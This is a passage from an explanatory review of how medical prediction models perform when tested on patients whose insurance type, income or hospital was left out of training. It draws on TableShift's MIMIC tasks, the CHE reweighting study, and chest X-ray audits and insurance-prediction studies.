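# Insurance type, income and hospital as test environments for medical prediction models

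## What is an environment, and why divide patients by insurance, income or hospital?

A medical prediction model uses information that a hospital or survey has already collected to estimate how likely a patient is to have an outcome, such as death during a hospital stay. Researchers usually train the model on some of the patients in a dataset and test it on others chosen at random from the same dataset. The result is a fair guide to how well the model will perform on similar patients, but a poorer guide for other kinds of patients.

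Suppose a team trains a model to predict death among intensive care patients, using only data from patients with private insurance. Most of these patients are of working age, because most Americans with private insurance get it through a job. A hospital then uses the model on patients with Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The model must now predict deaths among 80-year-olds with several chronic illnesses, although its training data included hardly any such patients. It might be about as accurate as before or much less accurate, and testing it on randomly chosen privately insured patients would not show which.

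Researchers can simulate this situation with old data by training a model without the Medicare patients and then testing it on them. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built a similar test of mortality prediction in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. It is one of 15 tasks in TableShift, their public collection for testing models on tabular data (rows of patients, columns of numbers and categories). The training set excludes everyone with Medicare or Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the test set consists of those two groups.

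### Environments and the shift gap

An environment is a group of patients, such as all those with one type of insurance or from one hospital, that researchers treat as one source of data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses the word in a study of intensive care data from four regions. Gardner and colleagues call the same thing a domain.

Some notation helps. Write x for a patient's inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory results), y for the outcome (died or survived), and P_d for the distribution of x and y in environment d. The training data and the test data are then two mixtures of environments:

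P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) · P_d

The weight q_d is the share of patients who come from environment d. A random split gives the training and test mixtures the same weights, apart from chance. A held-out environment has a training weight of zero and appears only in the test data. In the example above, private insurance has a training weight of 1 and Medicare has a test weight of 1. TableShift's mortality task has several insurance types in its training data, which matters because some training methods compare environments and so need at least two.

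The same model then gets two tests. The in-distribution test uses new patients from the training environments, and the out-of-distribution test uses patients from the held-out environment. The shift gap is the difference:

shift gap = out-of-distribution performance − in-distribution performance

If a model is right about 90% of new privately insured patients and 86% of Medicare patients (invented figures), the shift gap is −4 percentage points. Both figures come from patients outside the training set, so the gap excludes the usual drop in accuracy from training data to new data.

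The shift gap alone doesn't show why a model performs worse on the held-out group. Medicare patients, for example, may be harder to predict even for a model trained only on Medicare patients. A hospital should still care about the gap in that case, but adding Medicare patients to the training data would not close it. To tell whether the cause is the training data or the patients, researchers need to compare the model with a second one trained on data from the held-out group.

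A held-out test also differs from a subgroup audit, which compares a model's performance across groups that were all present in training. *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) and *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) report such audits of predictions of death in intensive care, with insurance type as one of the groupings. An audit can show that a model does worse for Medicaid patients, but not how it would do for them if none had been in the training data.

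### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

**Covariate shift** is a change between environments in the distribution of the inputs, p(x). Medicare patients are older than privately insured ones, so weak kidneys and hearts are more common among them. An 80-year-old with a given set of results might be just as likely to die under either kind of insurance, but the private-insurance training data contain few such people.

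**Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, p(y). Röösli and colleagues worked with MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. In the subset they used, the patient died before leaving hospital in 15.3% of intensive care stays covered by Medicare and 10.2% of those covered by private insurance. The gap was smaller in their second dataset, from Stanford, where the figures were 10.5% and 9.1%.

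**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of the outcome given the same inputs. Death in hospital, for example, depends partly on where people die. If one hospital moves dying patients to a hospice and another keeps them on the ward, patients with the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results will die in hospital less often at the first. Such an effect is possible because many intensive care patients die after discharge. In MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, 11.6% of intensive care stays were followed by a death in hospital and 38.6% by a death within one year (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Many of the later deaths presumably had nothing to do with discharge policy.

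Gardner and colleagues point out that almost every real shift is a mixture of all three, in unknown proportions. The three also depend on one another. The base rate, meaning the share of patients in a group who have the outcome, is the average of p(y|x) over the patients in that group, so a change in who the patients are will usually change it. For example, Röösli and colleagues report that in MIMIC-III, death followed 11.1% of stays at ages 50 to 69 and 16.5% at ages 70 to 89. One insurance group might have 80% of its stays in the younger band and 20% in the older, and another group might have the reverse. If the risk within each band were the same in both groups, the first group would have a base rate of 0.8 × 11.1 + 0.2 × 16.5 = 12.2% and the second 15.4%, a difference of about three points due only to age.

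For this reason, label shift in the narrow textbook sense, where only p(y) changes, is probably rare between insurance groups. Gardner and colleagues use the term for any change in p(y), whatever else changes, and this broader sense is the practical one for medical data.

### Who has which insurance in the United States

The United States has no single insurer for everyone. Who pays for a person's care depends mostly on age, disability, income and work, so a patient's insurance type gives information about all of these.

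Medicare is a federal programme that most people join at 65, regardless of income, though some younger people qualify through long-term disability or kidney failure. The Medicare label therefore mainly indicates a patient's age. Medicare accounts for 58% of the stays in Röösli and colleagues' MIMIC-III data.

Medicaid is for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states fund it jointly, and each state runs its own version, with its own rules about which children, pregnant women, disabled people and other adults can join. These rules also change over time. Since 2014 states have been able to admit nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line, so a Medicaid patient from 2005 and one from 2018 may have qualified on different grounds. Some people have both Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare generally pays first for them, and a database that records only one insurance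 type per patient will probably list them under Medicare, so the Medicare group includes a good number of poor older people.

People get private insurance through an employer or buy it themselves. This requires a job or money, often a family member's, so private insurance is associated with working age and, roughly, with higher income.

The remaining payers are smaller programmes, which different code lists group differently. ACHI's *Appendix G*, a list of payment codes from the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement, has a category for other government payers that includes the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, the Indian Health Service and state programmes. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, lists codes for Alaska that put the Indian Health Service and veterans' care under "other", along with workers' compensation for injuries on the job. Self-pay means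 that the bill goes to the patient, and ACHI treats it as a sign that the patient has no insurance.

Both Chen and colleagues and Röösli and colleagues use insurance type as a proxy for socioeconomic status. How well this works depends on which types are compared. Medicare patients differ from privately insured patients mainly in being older. Comparing Medicaid with private insurance comes much closer to comparing poor patients with better-off ones. In MIMIC-III, these two groups have almost the same base rate of death in hospital, at 10.3% of Medicaid stays and 10.2% of privately insured stays.

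### The poverty-income ratio

A survey can record income directly, and US health surveys usually express it as the poverty-income ratio (PIR). This is a family's yearly income divided by the official poverty guideline for a family of that size in that year. The Department of Health and Human Services issues the guidelines each year, with separate figures for Alaska and Hawaii, and the government uses them to decide who can get food assistance and similar help.

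If a family of three has an income of $36,000 and the guideline for three people that year is $25,000 (round figures, for illustration), their PIR is 36,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.44. If they then have a baby and the guideline for four people is $30,000, the same income gives a PIR of 36,000 ÷ 30,000 = 1.2.

The change could move this family between an experiment's training and test data. In TableShift's task on lead in children's blood, Gardner and colleagues train on children from families above a PIR of 1.3 and hold out the poorer ones. They chose 1.3 because it is the upper limit of the lowest income category in the survey they used. The ratio is also crude in other ways. It ignores savings, and it uses the same guideline for Boston and rural Mississippi, although rents differ greatly between them.

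### The databases

MIMIC-III holds the records of 38,597 adults admitted to intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that 11.5% of hospital admissions ended in death and that the patients' median age was 65.8, so roughly half were old enough for Medicare.

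MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. Its current release, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022 and has 94,458 intensive care stays. If a model is trained on MIMIC-III, testing it on MIMIC-IV does not show how it performs at a new hospital, and some patients may be in both databases because they overlap by several years.

The eICU database covers many more hospitals than MIMIC, with 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues drew it from a remote monitoring service for intensive care units (*The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, 2018). It gives each hospital's region, number of beds and teaching status, although the region is unknown for 12.5% and the number of beds for 20.1%. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III does not take part in the service, so the two sources are independent.

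NHANES, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, covers both sick and healthy people, unlike a hospital database. Each year, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention interviews and examines a nationally representative sample of about 5,000 people and tests their blood in a laboratory. Each record can therefore include both family income and a measured result, as required for an experiment on income and blood lead.

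### Why these groupings

One reason to divide patients by insurance or hospital is that the data are usually already grouped that way. According to the documentation from MIT, which publishes MIMIC, the insurance field comes straight from the hospital's admissions system. Hospital records seldom include family income, so insurance is often the closest measure researchers have. Dividing patients by hospital is even easier, since any database with more than one hospital needs some code to tell them apart.

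A patient's insurance can change from one admission to the next, so the same person may belong to two environments, and researchers have to check that no patient is on both sides of a split. The insurance categories can also be too coarse. Up to version 2.2, MIMIC-IV had only Medicare, Medicaid and "other". In Johnson and colleagues' 2023 description of version 2.2, "other" covers 47.2% of intensive care stays. Researchers could not have run the private-to-Medicare experiment on those data because private insurance had no separate label. Version 3.0, from July 2024, added private insurance, self-pay and "no charge".

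One reason to divide patients by insurance, income or hospital is that these labels reflect differences in how people reach care, what treatment they get and what staff write down. Someone who fears the bill may come to hospital later and sicker. Hospitals also differ in which drugs they try first. Differences in recording are the easiest to document. Röösli and colleagues found that height was missing for 81% of stays in their Boston data and about 10% at Stanford, and that the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes was missing for 70.5% and 43.5%. A model that relies on either measurement has much less data to use in Boston, even if the patients are similar. Income also affects who gets into a dataset. Gardner and colleagues note that poor families are less likely to take part in medical studies, especially ones that require a visit for a blood test, so a training set with no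 poor children is an exaggerated version of a real shortage.

Chest X-rays provide some direct evidence that patient data differ by insurance type. Hamidi, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2025) trained image models to predict a patient's insurance type from normal chest X-rays. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The later version of the study, *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, reports an AUC of about 0.70 on X-rays from the MIMIC project and 0.68 on a second collection, CheXpert. Age could explain this, since Medicare mainly covers people 65 and older, but Hamidi and colleagues report that the signal persisted when they controlled for age, race and sex. A model with an AUC of 0.70 does well above guessing but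 is far from reliable for any single patient. The result is a reason to expect some covariate shift between insurance groups, even in images with no visible disease. Testing whether that shift makes a model worse at predicting death or illness would take a separate experiment, with one of the groups held out.

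## What happens when a model is tested on patients with a different type of insurance?

Two of the 15 tasks in TableShift use intensive care records to test models on patients whose type of insurance was left out of training. One task is to predict whether a patient will die before leaving hospital, and the other is to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Gardner and colleagues' best models were roughly 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate on the left-out insurance groups than on new patients from the training groups.

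Performance does not always drop, though. In a separate study, models trained on Medicare patients to predict future diagnoses were tested on patients with other insurance. Compared with a random split of the same database, scores were lower in MIMIC-III and higher in MIMIC-IV.

### The design of the two TableShift tasks

Both tasks start from MIMIC-Extract, a public program that turns the raw MIMIC-III records into a table. It standardises units, corrects outliers and drops measurements that are missing too often. It keeps only each patient's first known stay in intensive care, and only if the patient was at least 15 years old and the stay lasted at least 12 hours but less than 10 days. TableShift's version has 23,944 stays. Because each patient contributes only one stay, nobody can be on both sides of a split, even if their insurance later changed.

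The inputs are demographic details plus the vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's first 24 hours. Gardner and colleagues use only early data because a prediction is most useful while doctors can still change the treatment.

For length of stay, the model predicts whether the stay will exceed three days. The main table of the TableShift paper gives the threshold as three hours, but this is a misprint. The paper's detailed description gives three days, and every stay in the data lasts at least 12 hours, so a three-hour threshold would put all patients in the same class. For mortality, the outcome is death at any point in the hospital visit, including on another ward after leaving intensive care.

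The two tasks hold out different groups:

| | Length of stay | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out insurance | Medicare | Medicare and Medicaid |
| Training patients | 8,634 | 7,116 |
| Validation patients, same insurance as training | 1,079 | 889 |
| In-distribution test patients | 1,080 | 890 |
| Out-of-distribution test patients | 11,835 | 13,544 |

Another 1,316 and 1,505 patients from the held-out groups form a validation set. For each training method, Gardner and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation patients from the training groups, so the Medicare patients had no influence on the choice.

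The test group is larger than the training group in both tasks because it consists of the Medicare patients, who make up more than half of all patients.

The table also allows an estimate of how many held-out patients have Medicaid. Counting the validation sets, the mortality task holds out 15,049 patients and the length-of-stay task 13,151. Both tasks divide the same 23,944 stays, so the difference of 1,898 should be the number of Medicaid patients. About 87% of the held-out patients in the mortality task therefore have Medicare, and the result mostly concerns a move from younger patients to older ones. Gardner and colleagues give no separate accuracy for Medicaid, and a model could do quite badly on those patients without much effect on its overall accuracy.

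### How much accuracy the models lost

The strongest models on these tasks were CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, three programs for building gradient-boosted trees. Each one builds a long series of small decision trees, in which every new tree corrects some of the errors that remain after the earlier ones. None of the three uses the insurance groups in training. Their results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

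| Task and model | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, CatBoost | 93.4% (91.4–94.8) | 89.2% (88.7–89.7) | −4.2 |
| Death, LightGBM | 94.6% (92.8–95.9) | 88.3% (87.7–88.8) | −6.3 |
| Death, XGBoost | 92.7% (90.8–94.3) | 88.2% (87.6–88.7) | −4.5 |
| Length of stay, CatBoost | 71.0% (68.2–73.7) | 67.4% (66.5–68.2) | −3.6 |
| Length of stay, LightGBM | 68.9% (66.0–71.6) | 65.5% (64.6–66.3) | −3.4 |
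| Length of stay, XGBoost | 71.0% (68.2–73.7) | 66.9% (66.0–67.7) | −4.1 |

Gardner and colleagues report main gaps of −6.30 points for death and −3.39 points for length of stay, which match the LightGBM rows. In the mortality task, LightGBM was wrong about roughly 48 of the 890 in-distribution test patients (5.4%) and 11.7% of the Medicare and Medicaid patients, so its error rate more than doubled. Deaths were also more common in the Medicare and Medicaid group (12.4% against 8.5%), which can lower accuracy by itself.

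The length-of-stay gap is less certain than the mortality gap. Its standard error is 1.5 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval of −6.3 to −0.5 points. The mortality gap has a standard error of 0.8 points and an interval of about −7.9 to −4.7. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small in-distribution test sets. In the mortality task, in-distribution accuracy was measured on 890 people and out-of-distribution accuracy on 13,544.

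For the same reason, CatBoost's smaller drop of 4.2 points, compared with 6.3 for LightGBM, is weak evidence that it is much more robust. More than half of the difference between the two drops comes from the in-distribution test, where LightGBM scored 1.2 points higher, a difference of about 11 patients. CatBoost was also slightly more accurate on the held-out patients, and that accuracy would matter more than either drop to a hospital choosing between the two models for Medicare patients.

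The main results come from a single round of tuning for each model. Gardner and colleagues repeated the process with different random seeds for three other tasks and found very little change, so luck in training is probably not the main cause of the gaps.

The way they chose the tasks is a bigger problem for estimating how insurance splits usually turn out. They kept a task only if well-tuned tree models had a statistically significant shift gap. If a dataset had a realistic split that they expected to cause a drop, they used it as long as the gap was at least one point. Otherwise they held out each group in turn and picked the split with the largest gap. They do not say which procedure led to the two insurance splits, or why one holds out Medicaid and the other does not. Either way, they would have excluded an insurance split with no gap. The two tasks are good evidence that accuracy can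 drop between insurance groups, but they can't show how often it drops or by how much on average.

Gardner and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on Medicare patients, so the tasks can't show how much of each gap comes from leaving those patients out.

Gardner and colleagues tried to measure how much the inputs differed between insurance groups. Their approximate measure of covariate shift gave about 64 billion for the mortality task and 56 billion for length of stay, while no other task in TableShift exceeded 44,000. These figures are poor evidence that insurance groups differ a million times more than, for example, types of college, because a distance that adds up differences across columns can get very large in a table with many columns, especially if the columns have different units. The intensive care tables have so many columns that even a small version of one neural network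 would have needed over 13 billion parameters. Gardner and colleagues call these measures approximations that cannot establish what caused a gap.

### Training on Medicare to predict future diagnoses

In *Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records*, Luo, Liu and Liu (2022) propose a reason why a model might fail on patients with a different type of insurance, and a method called Causal Healthcare Embedding (CHE) to prevent this failure.

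Their models use the billing codes for diagnoses and procedures from a patient's earlier hospital visits to predict the diagnosis codes for the next visit. Luo and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than three admissions, which left 1,970 patients in MIMIC-III and 10,023 in MIMIC-IV. A visit has 13 or 14 codes on average, and the model chooses from 3,320 possible diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III and 6,274 in MIMIC-IV.

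Doctors choose treatments based on diagnoses, so the two tend to occur together. Patients with diabetes often take insulin, for example, and diabetes can also damage the eyes. If nearly every diabetic patient in the training data takes insulin, a model can't learn from that data whether the eye disease is associated with the diabetes or with the insulin.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 patients in the training data have diabetes, all of them take insulin, and 300 later develop an eye disease. Nobody without diabetes takes insulin. One model uses only the diabetes code to predict the eye disease, and another uses only the insulin code. Both predict a 30% risk for the same 1,000 people, so no test on similar patients can distinguish them. If both models are then used for patients whose insurance does not cover insulin and who take other drugs instead, the first still predicts a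 30% risk for those with diabetes, but the second treats them as if they had no diabetes.

Luo and colleagues suggest that insurance could cause a covariate shift, since some plans might pay for insulin and others might lead doctors to try diet or drugs such as exenatide and liraglutide. The mix of inputs would then change, while the effect of diabetes on the eyes would stay the same.

The example is plausible but fits the data only loosely. The models receive procedure codes, which mainly cover operations and other interventions, while MIMIC stores drug prescriptions in a separate table. For the example to apply, insurance would have to affect which procedures patients get by enough to change the predictions.

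### How the reweighting works

CHE tries to break the link between diagnoses and procedures by changing how much each training example counts. A neural network first turns a patient's past diagnoses into a short list of numbers and their past procedures into a second list of the same length, r, which is 16, 32 or 64. Luo and colleagues then measure how strongly the two lists depend on each other with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). In theory, HSIC is zero when two quantities are independent and larger when they are related. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line. They calculate it as

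HSIC = Tr(K_d J K_p J) / (r − 1)²

K_d is a table of the similarity between every pair of numbers in the diagnosis list. The similarity of two numbers a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/σ²), which is 1 if they are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ. K_p is the same kind of table for the procedure list, J subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC is large if positions with similar numbers in one list also tend to have similar numbers in the other.

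Every visit starts with a weight of 1, and training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and train the network to predict the next diagnoses, counting each error in proportion to its weight.
2. Keep the network fixed and change the weights to make HSIC smaller.

In the insulin example, the method is meant to give more weight to patients who have diabetes without insulin, or insulin without diabetes, so that the network can learn what each code contributes. It doesn't use insurance labels, and researchers can add it to most existing networks.

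With the published formula, HSIC can fall toward zero even if diagnoses and procedures remain as closely linked as before. Each weight multiplies both of a patient's lists, so if the weights get close to zero, all the numbers in the lists do too, and every similarity approaches 1. Nothing in the equations keeps the weights away from zero, although the code might. Luo and colleagues report that HSIC fell more than a thousandfold during training, but on its own this is weak evidence that the network stopped relying on the link.

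The results also depend on the coefficient that controls how strongly the method reduces HSIC. Luo and colleagues found that values of 0.1 or 0.3 worked best. With values of 3 or 10, the main scores fell by more than 30% on MIMIC-III.

### Gains on the random and insurance splits

Luo and colleagues tested CHE with five existing networks for medical records: LSTM, RETAIN, Dipole, ConCare and StageNet. They ran each with and without CHE on two kinds of split, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

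The random split used 75% of the patients for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. The insurance split used 70% of the Medicare data for training and the other 30% for validation. Its test patients were those with private insurance in MIMIC-III and those with "other" insurance in MIMIC-IV, where the version used had no separate label for private insurance.

Luo and colleagues report two kinds of score, each calculated for the model's top 10 and top 20 diagnoses. Accuracy at 10 is the number of correct diagnoses among the model's ten highest-ranked, divided by ten or by the number of true diagnoses, whichever is smaller. NDCG at 10 uses the same ten diagnoses but gives more credit for correct ones near the top of the list. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

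CHE improved performance by a relative 4.1% on the random splits and 10.1% on the insurance splits, averaged over networks, databases and scores. For example, NDCG at 10 for LSTM on the MIMIC-III insurance split rose from 0.208 to 0.218, an absolute gain of 0.01 and a relative gain of almost 5%. Permutation weighting, a competing reweighting method, improved the insurance-split averages by only 0.4% to 1.5%.

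The average gain was larger on the insurance splits, as the insulin argument would lead us to expect. But the average depends a good deal on StageNet, which gained 17.5% on the insurance splits and 2.2% on the random ones. Without StageNet, the averages are 8.2% and 4.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that training happened to go especially well for StageNet with CHE, and they don't claim that insurance affects StageNet more than other networks.

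### A held-out group can be easier to predict

The scores without CHE are more informative about insurance itself. Luo and colleagues present the insurance split as the harder test, but their own tables support this only for MIMIC-III. These are the NDCG at 10 scores of the five networks in their ordinary form:

| Network | MIMIC-III, random split | MIMIC-III, Medicare to private | MIMIC-IV, random split | MIMIC-IV, Medicare to other |
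|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.265 | 0.208 | 0.347 | 0.440 |
| RETAIN | 0.341 | 0.239 | 0.410 | 0.520 |
| Dipole | 0.307 | 0.229 | 0.380 | 0.474 |
| ConCare | 0.296 | 0.214 | 0.375 | 0.491 |
| StageNet | 0.336 | 0.215 | 0.398 | 0.572 |

On the insurance split, all five networks score 21% to 36% lower in relative terms in MIMIC-III, but 25% to 44% higher in MIMIC-IV. The other three scores follow the same pattern for every network. StageNet has both the largest fall and the largest rise.

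A group that was absent from training can be easier to predict than the usual mix of patients. When someone comes to hospital every few weeks for the same treatment and gets nearly the same codes each time, even a crude model can predict their next visit by repeating the last one. If such patients are more common in the "other" group than among Medicare patients, the scores could rise even though the model was not trained on anyone with that insurance. Luo and colleagues do not report how often codes repeat, so this is only a guess about MIMIC-IV.

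Neither the fall nor the rise is a shift gap. Calculating one also requires testing the Medicare-trained models on new Medicare patients, but Luo and colleagues used all the Medicare data for training and validation. Several things change at once in the comparison with the random split.

The most obvious difference is that the random test set contains patients with every type of insurance, including many with Medicare, while the insurance test set contains only one type. Outcomes may be easier to predict for some groups than for others, however the model was trained.

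The insurance split also has less training data than the random split. The random split trains on 75% of all patients, or about 1,480 people in MIMIC-III. If 58% of them had Medicare, as in Röösli and colleagues' MIMIC-III stays, the insurance split would train on about 800. This could explain some of the fall in MIMIC-III, but not the rise in MIMIC-IV, where the insurance split also trains on fewer patients.

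Luo and colleagues also don't explain how they assigned patients whose insurance changed between admissions. If they divided the data by visit, the same person could be in both the training and test sets, and many of that person's diagnoses would carry over. According to *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, fewer than 8% of patients in MIMIC-IV had more than one type of insurance. The share is probably higher among people with at least three admissions, because they had more chances to change insurance.

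A better experiment would train two models on equal numbers of people, one on Medicare patients only and the other on a mixture, and test both on the same privately insured patients. Any difference between their scores would come from who was in the training data. The experiment would also show whether CHE helps by removing a link that differs between insurers or mostly by improving the networks in general. Its gains on random splits suggest that general improvement accounts for at least some of the benefit.

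Even taken at face value, the gains from CHE are small compared with some of the differences between splits. On MIMIC-III, adding CHE improved StageNet's score on the insurance split from 0.215 to 0.230, still far below the 0.336 that StageNet reached without CHE on the random split.

The two studies also train their models in opposite directions. TableShift's models learn mainly from people of working age and are tested on older patients, while Luo and colleagues train on Medicare patients and test on groups that are mostly younger. The second direction seems likely to be easier, since older patients have a wider range of illnesses for a model to learn from. The MIMIC-IV scores fit that idea, but the MIMIC-III scores don't. The two studies can't be compared directly because their tasks are too different: one study's models predict a single yes or no, and the other's rank thousands of diagnoses.

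### Audits with every insurance group in the training data

Most research on insurance and medical prediction consists of subgroup audits. In one audit, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict death in intensive care, and psychiatric notes to predict readmission within 30 days. Error rates differed by insurance type in both tasks, although the training data included all the insurance groups.

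Chest X-rays have received more attention. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained image models to assign 14 diagnostic labels, using three public collections (MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert) and a dataset combining all three. They compared true positive rates, the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, by sex, age, race and insurance type. If a model flags 80 of 100 pneumonia patients with private insurance and 70 of 100 with Medicaid (invented figures), the difference is 10 percentage points.

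The gaps were smallest in the combined dataset, which suggests that more varied training data may help. This result is unlikely to extend to insurance. The combined dataset includes ChestX-ray8, which has no insurance labels, and CheXpert's only became available in 2024, so the 2020 insurance comparison would have had to rely on the MIMIC images.

A false negative matters most when the model declares a sick person healthy, because that person may then wait longer for care. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied this error in the same kind of models, again with three large collections and a combined one. They found that the models consistently underdiagnosed patients from groups that already receive worse care. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays* cites the two audits as evidence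 that models perform worse on low-income patients with public insurance and underdiagnose them more often.

A newer and much larger audit, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), covers 650,207 chest X-rays from six collections, as well as images of the skin and the eye. Only MIMIC-CXR (243,345 images) and CheXpert (157,865 images) record insurance. The researchers tested 117 models on each, covering 13 findings, and compared results for patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance. They classified each MIMIC patient by the insurance type that appeared most often across their admissions.

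The audit focuses on the decision threshold, the score above which a model flags a patient. Hospitals normally use the same threshold for everyone. Suppose a model scores every Medicaid patient 0.05 lower than a similar privately insured patient. It ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group, so the two AUCs are the same. But with a shared threshold of 0.5, it will miss more sick Medicaid patients, because those who should have scored 0.52 score 0.47. The audit's title attributes the differences by race and gender to this shared threshold. If the same is true for insurance, a gap in true positive rates would not mean that the model learned less about Medicaid patients, and a hospital might be able to reduce the gap without new training data.

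The chest X-ray audits measure missed diagnoses at a threshold, while TableShift measures overall accuracy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, which is one reason not to compare the size of an audit gap with the size of a shift gap.

The more basic difference is that an audited model has already learned from some Medicaid patients. If it still does worse for them, perhaps there were too few, their records were less complete, or their illnesses were harder to detect. An audit can complement a held-out test by supplying the comparison model that TableShift lacks. Researchers would train one model with Medicaid patients and one without, then test both on the same Medicaid patients. The difference in performance would measure the effect of leaving Medicaid patients out of training.

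### Can a model tell which insurance a patient has?

A model can also make different errors for different insurance groups if it has learned to recognise signs of a patient's insurance. Suppose the Medicaid patients in the training data had fewer recorded diagnoses, perhaps because they had less access to specialists. A model that could recognise these patients from an X-ray might learn to give them lower disease scores. It would be using insurance as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without being a sign of the illness, and this would improve its accuracy on a random split.

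Several groups have tested whether a model can predict a patient's insurance type. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that a model could do so with an AUC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.72). The researchers found that the model focused on joints and the edges of bones, which change with age, and suggested that it was using age as an indicator of insurance. The images do contain information about age, since their models could also predict it with an AUC of at least 0.90 in two of three datasets.

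A team led by Jason Adleberg at Mount Sinai in New York got almost the same result. AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye* reports an AUC of 0.709 for insurance, compared with 0.999 for sex and 0.917 for age group. The team used 55,174 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, plus images from CheXpert and its own hospitals. The patients were of all ages, with and without visible disease, so the model could have used age or disease to guess who had Medicare.

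*Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays*, whose published version appeared in July 2026, tries to remove both explanations. The researchers kept only patients under 65 and only frontal images that were labeled "no finding" and showed no medical devices. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC and 6,261 from CheXpert. The models had to distinguish private insurance from "public" insurance, which combined Medicare and Medicaid. If a patient had had several types of insurance, the researchers used the one that suggested the lowest income. No patient was in both the training and the test set.

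The researchers tried three kinds of image network. The AUCs of 0.70 on MIMIC and 0.68 on CheXpert came from the best one, DenseNet121. The weakest reached 0.618 and 0.606, so the amount of insurance information a model can extract depends a lot on the network. When the researchers assigned insurance labels at random and trained again, the AUCs of all three networks fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, which makes it unlikely that an error in the procedure produced the result.

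They then checked whether the image models were just recognising age, sex and race. The best of five simpler models given only these three facts reached an AUC of 0.59. They also trained on white patients only, because 27% of Black patients in the MIMIC training data had private insurance, compared with 44% of white patients. DenseNet121's AUC stayed almost the same on MIMIC, at 0.695, but fell to 0.654 on CheXpert, possibly because only about 2,500 images remained for training.

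These checks make race an unlikely explanation, at least in MIMIC, but they are less convincing for age. The researchers sorted patients into three age bands (1 to 39, 40 to 49 and 50 to 64). If the simpler models received only the band, they could not distinguish a 51-year-old from a 64-year-old, which an image model may well be able to do. However, the AUC stayed near 0.70 after everyone over 65 was removed, as in the two earlier studies. It should have dropped if age had been the main signal in those studies, although the studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

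The researchers also tested whether the signal came from a particular part of the image. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and blacked out one at a time. The network they used for this test had an AUC of 0.668 on whole images and at least 0.651 with any one square blacked out. With only one square visible, the AUC was between 0.592 and 0.638, with the higher values in the upper and middle chest. The information seems to be spread across the whole image, so a single visible mark, such as a label in one corner, probably doesn't explain the result.

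It is still unclear where the signal comes from. Different hospitals or machines could leave traces in the images, but the signal was strongest in MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital. The researchers think that part of it reflects the effects of nutrition, stress and other illnesses on patients' bones and soft tissue. A simpler possibility is that a model detects frailty or kidney disease. Medicare patients under 65 are mostly disabled or have kidney failure, so the "public" group includes people with serious chronic illness, and "no finding" only means that none of the listed chest conditions was present. A separate test of Medicaid against private insurance, without the Medicare patients, would help to rule this out.

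## What happens when a model is tested on poorer patients than it was trained on?

Very few studies leave poorer patients out of training and then test a model on them. In the clearest example, TableShift's childhood lead task, Gardner and colleagues trained models on children from better-off families and tested them on children from poorer ones. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 92.0%. Predicting a normal lead level for every child would give the same two scores, so the drop does not show that the models learned anything that holds only for better-off children.

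Most other clinical studies of income are subgroup audits. Several found that models performed slightly worse for poorer patients, but one model performed much better for them.

### The childhood lead task

Lead harms the developing nervous system, but most children with lead in their blood have no obvious symptoms. A laboratory test can detect it but takes time and money. The task simulates screening children with a cheap questionnaire to find those most likely to need the test. The models use answers to NHANES questions to predict whether a child's blood lead is above 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. The correct labels come from the survey's laboratory results.

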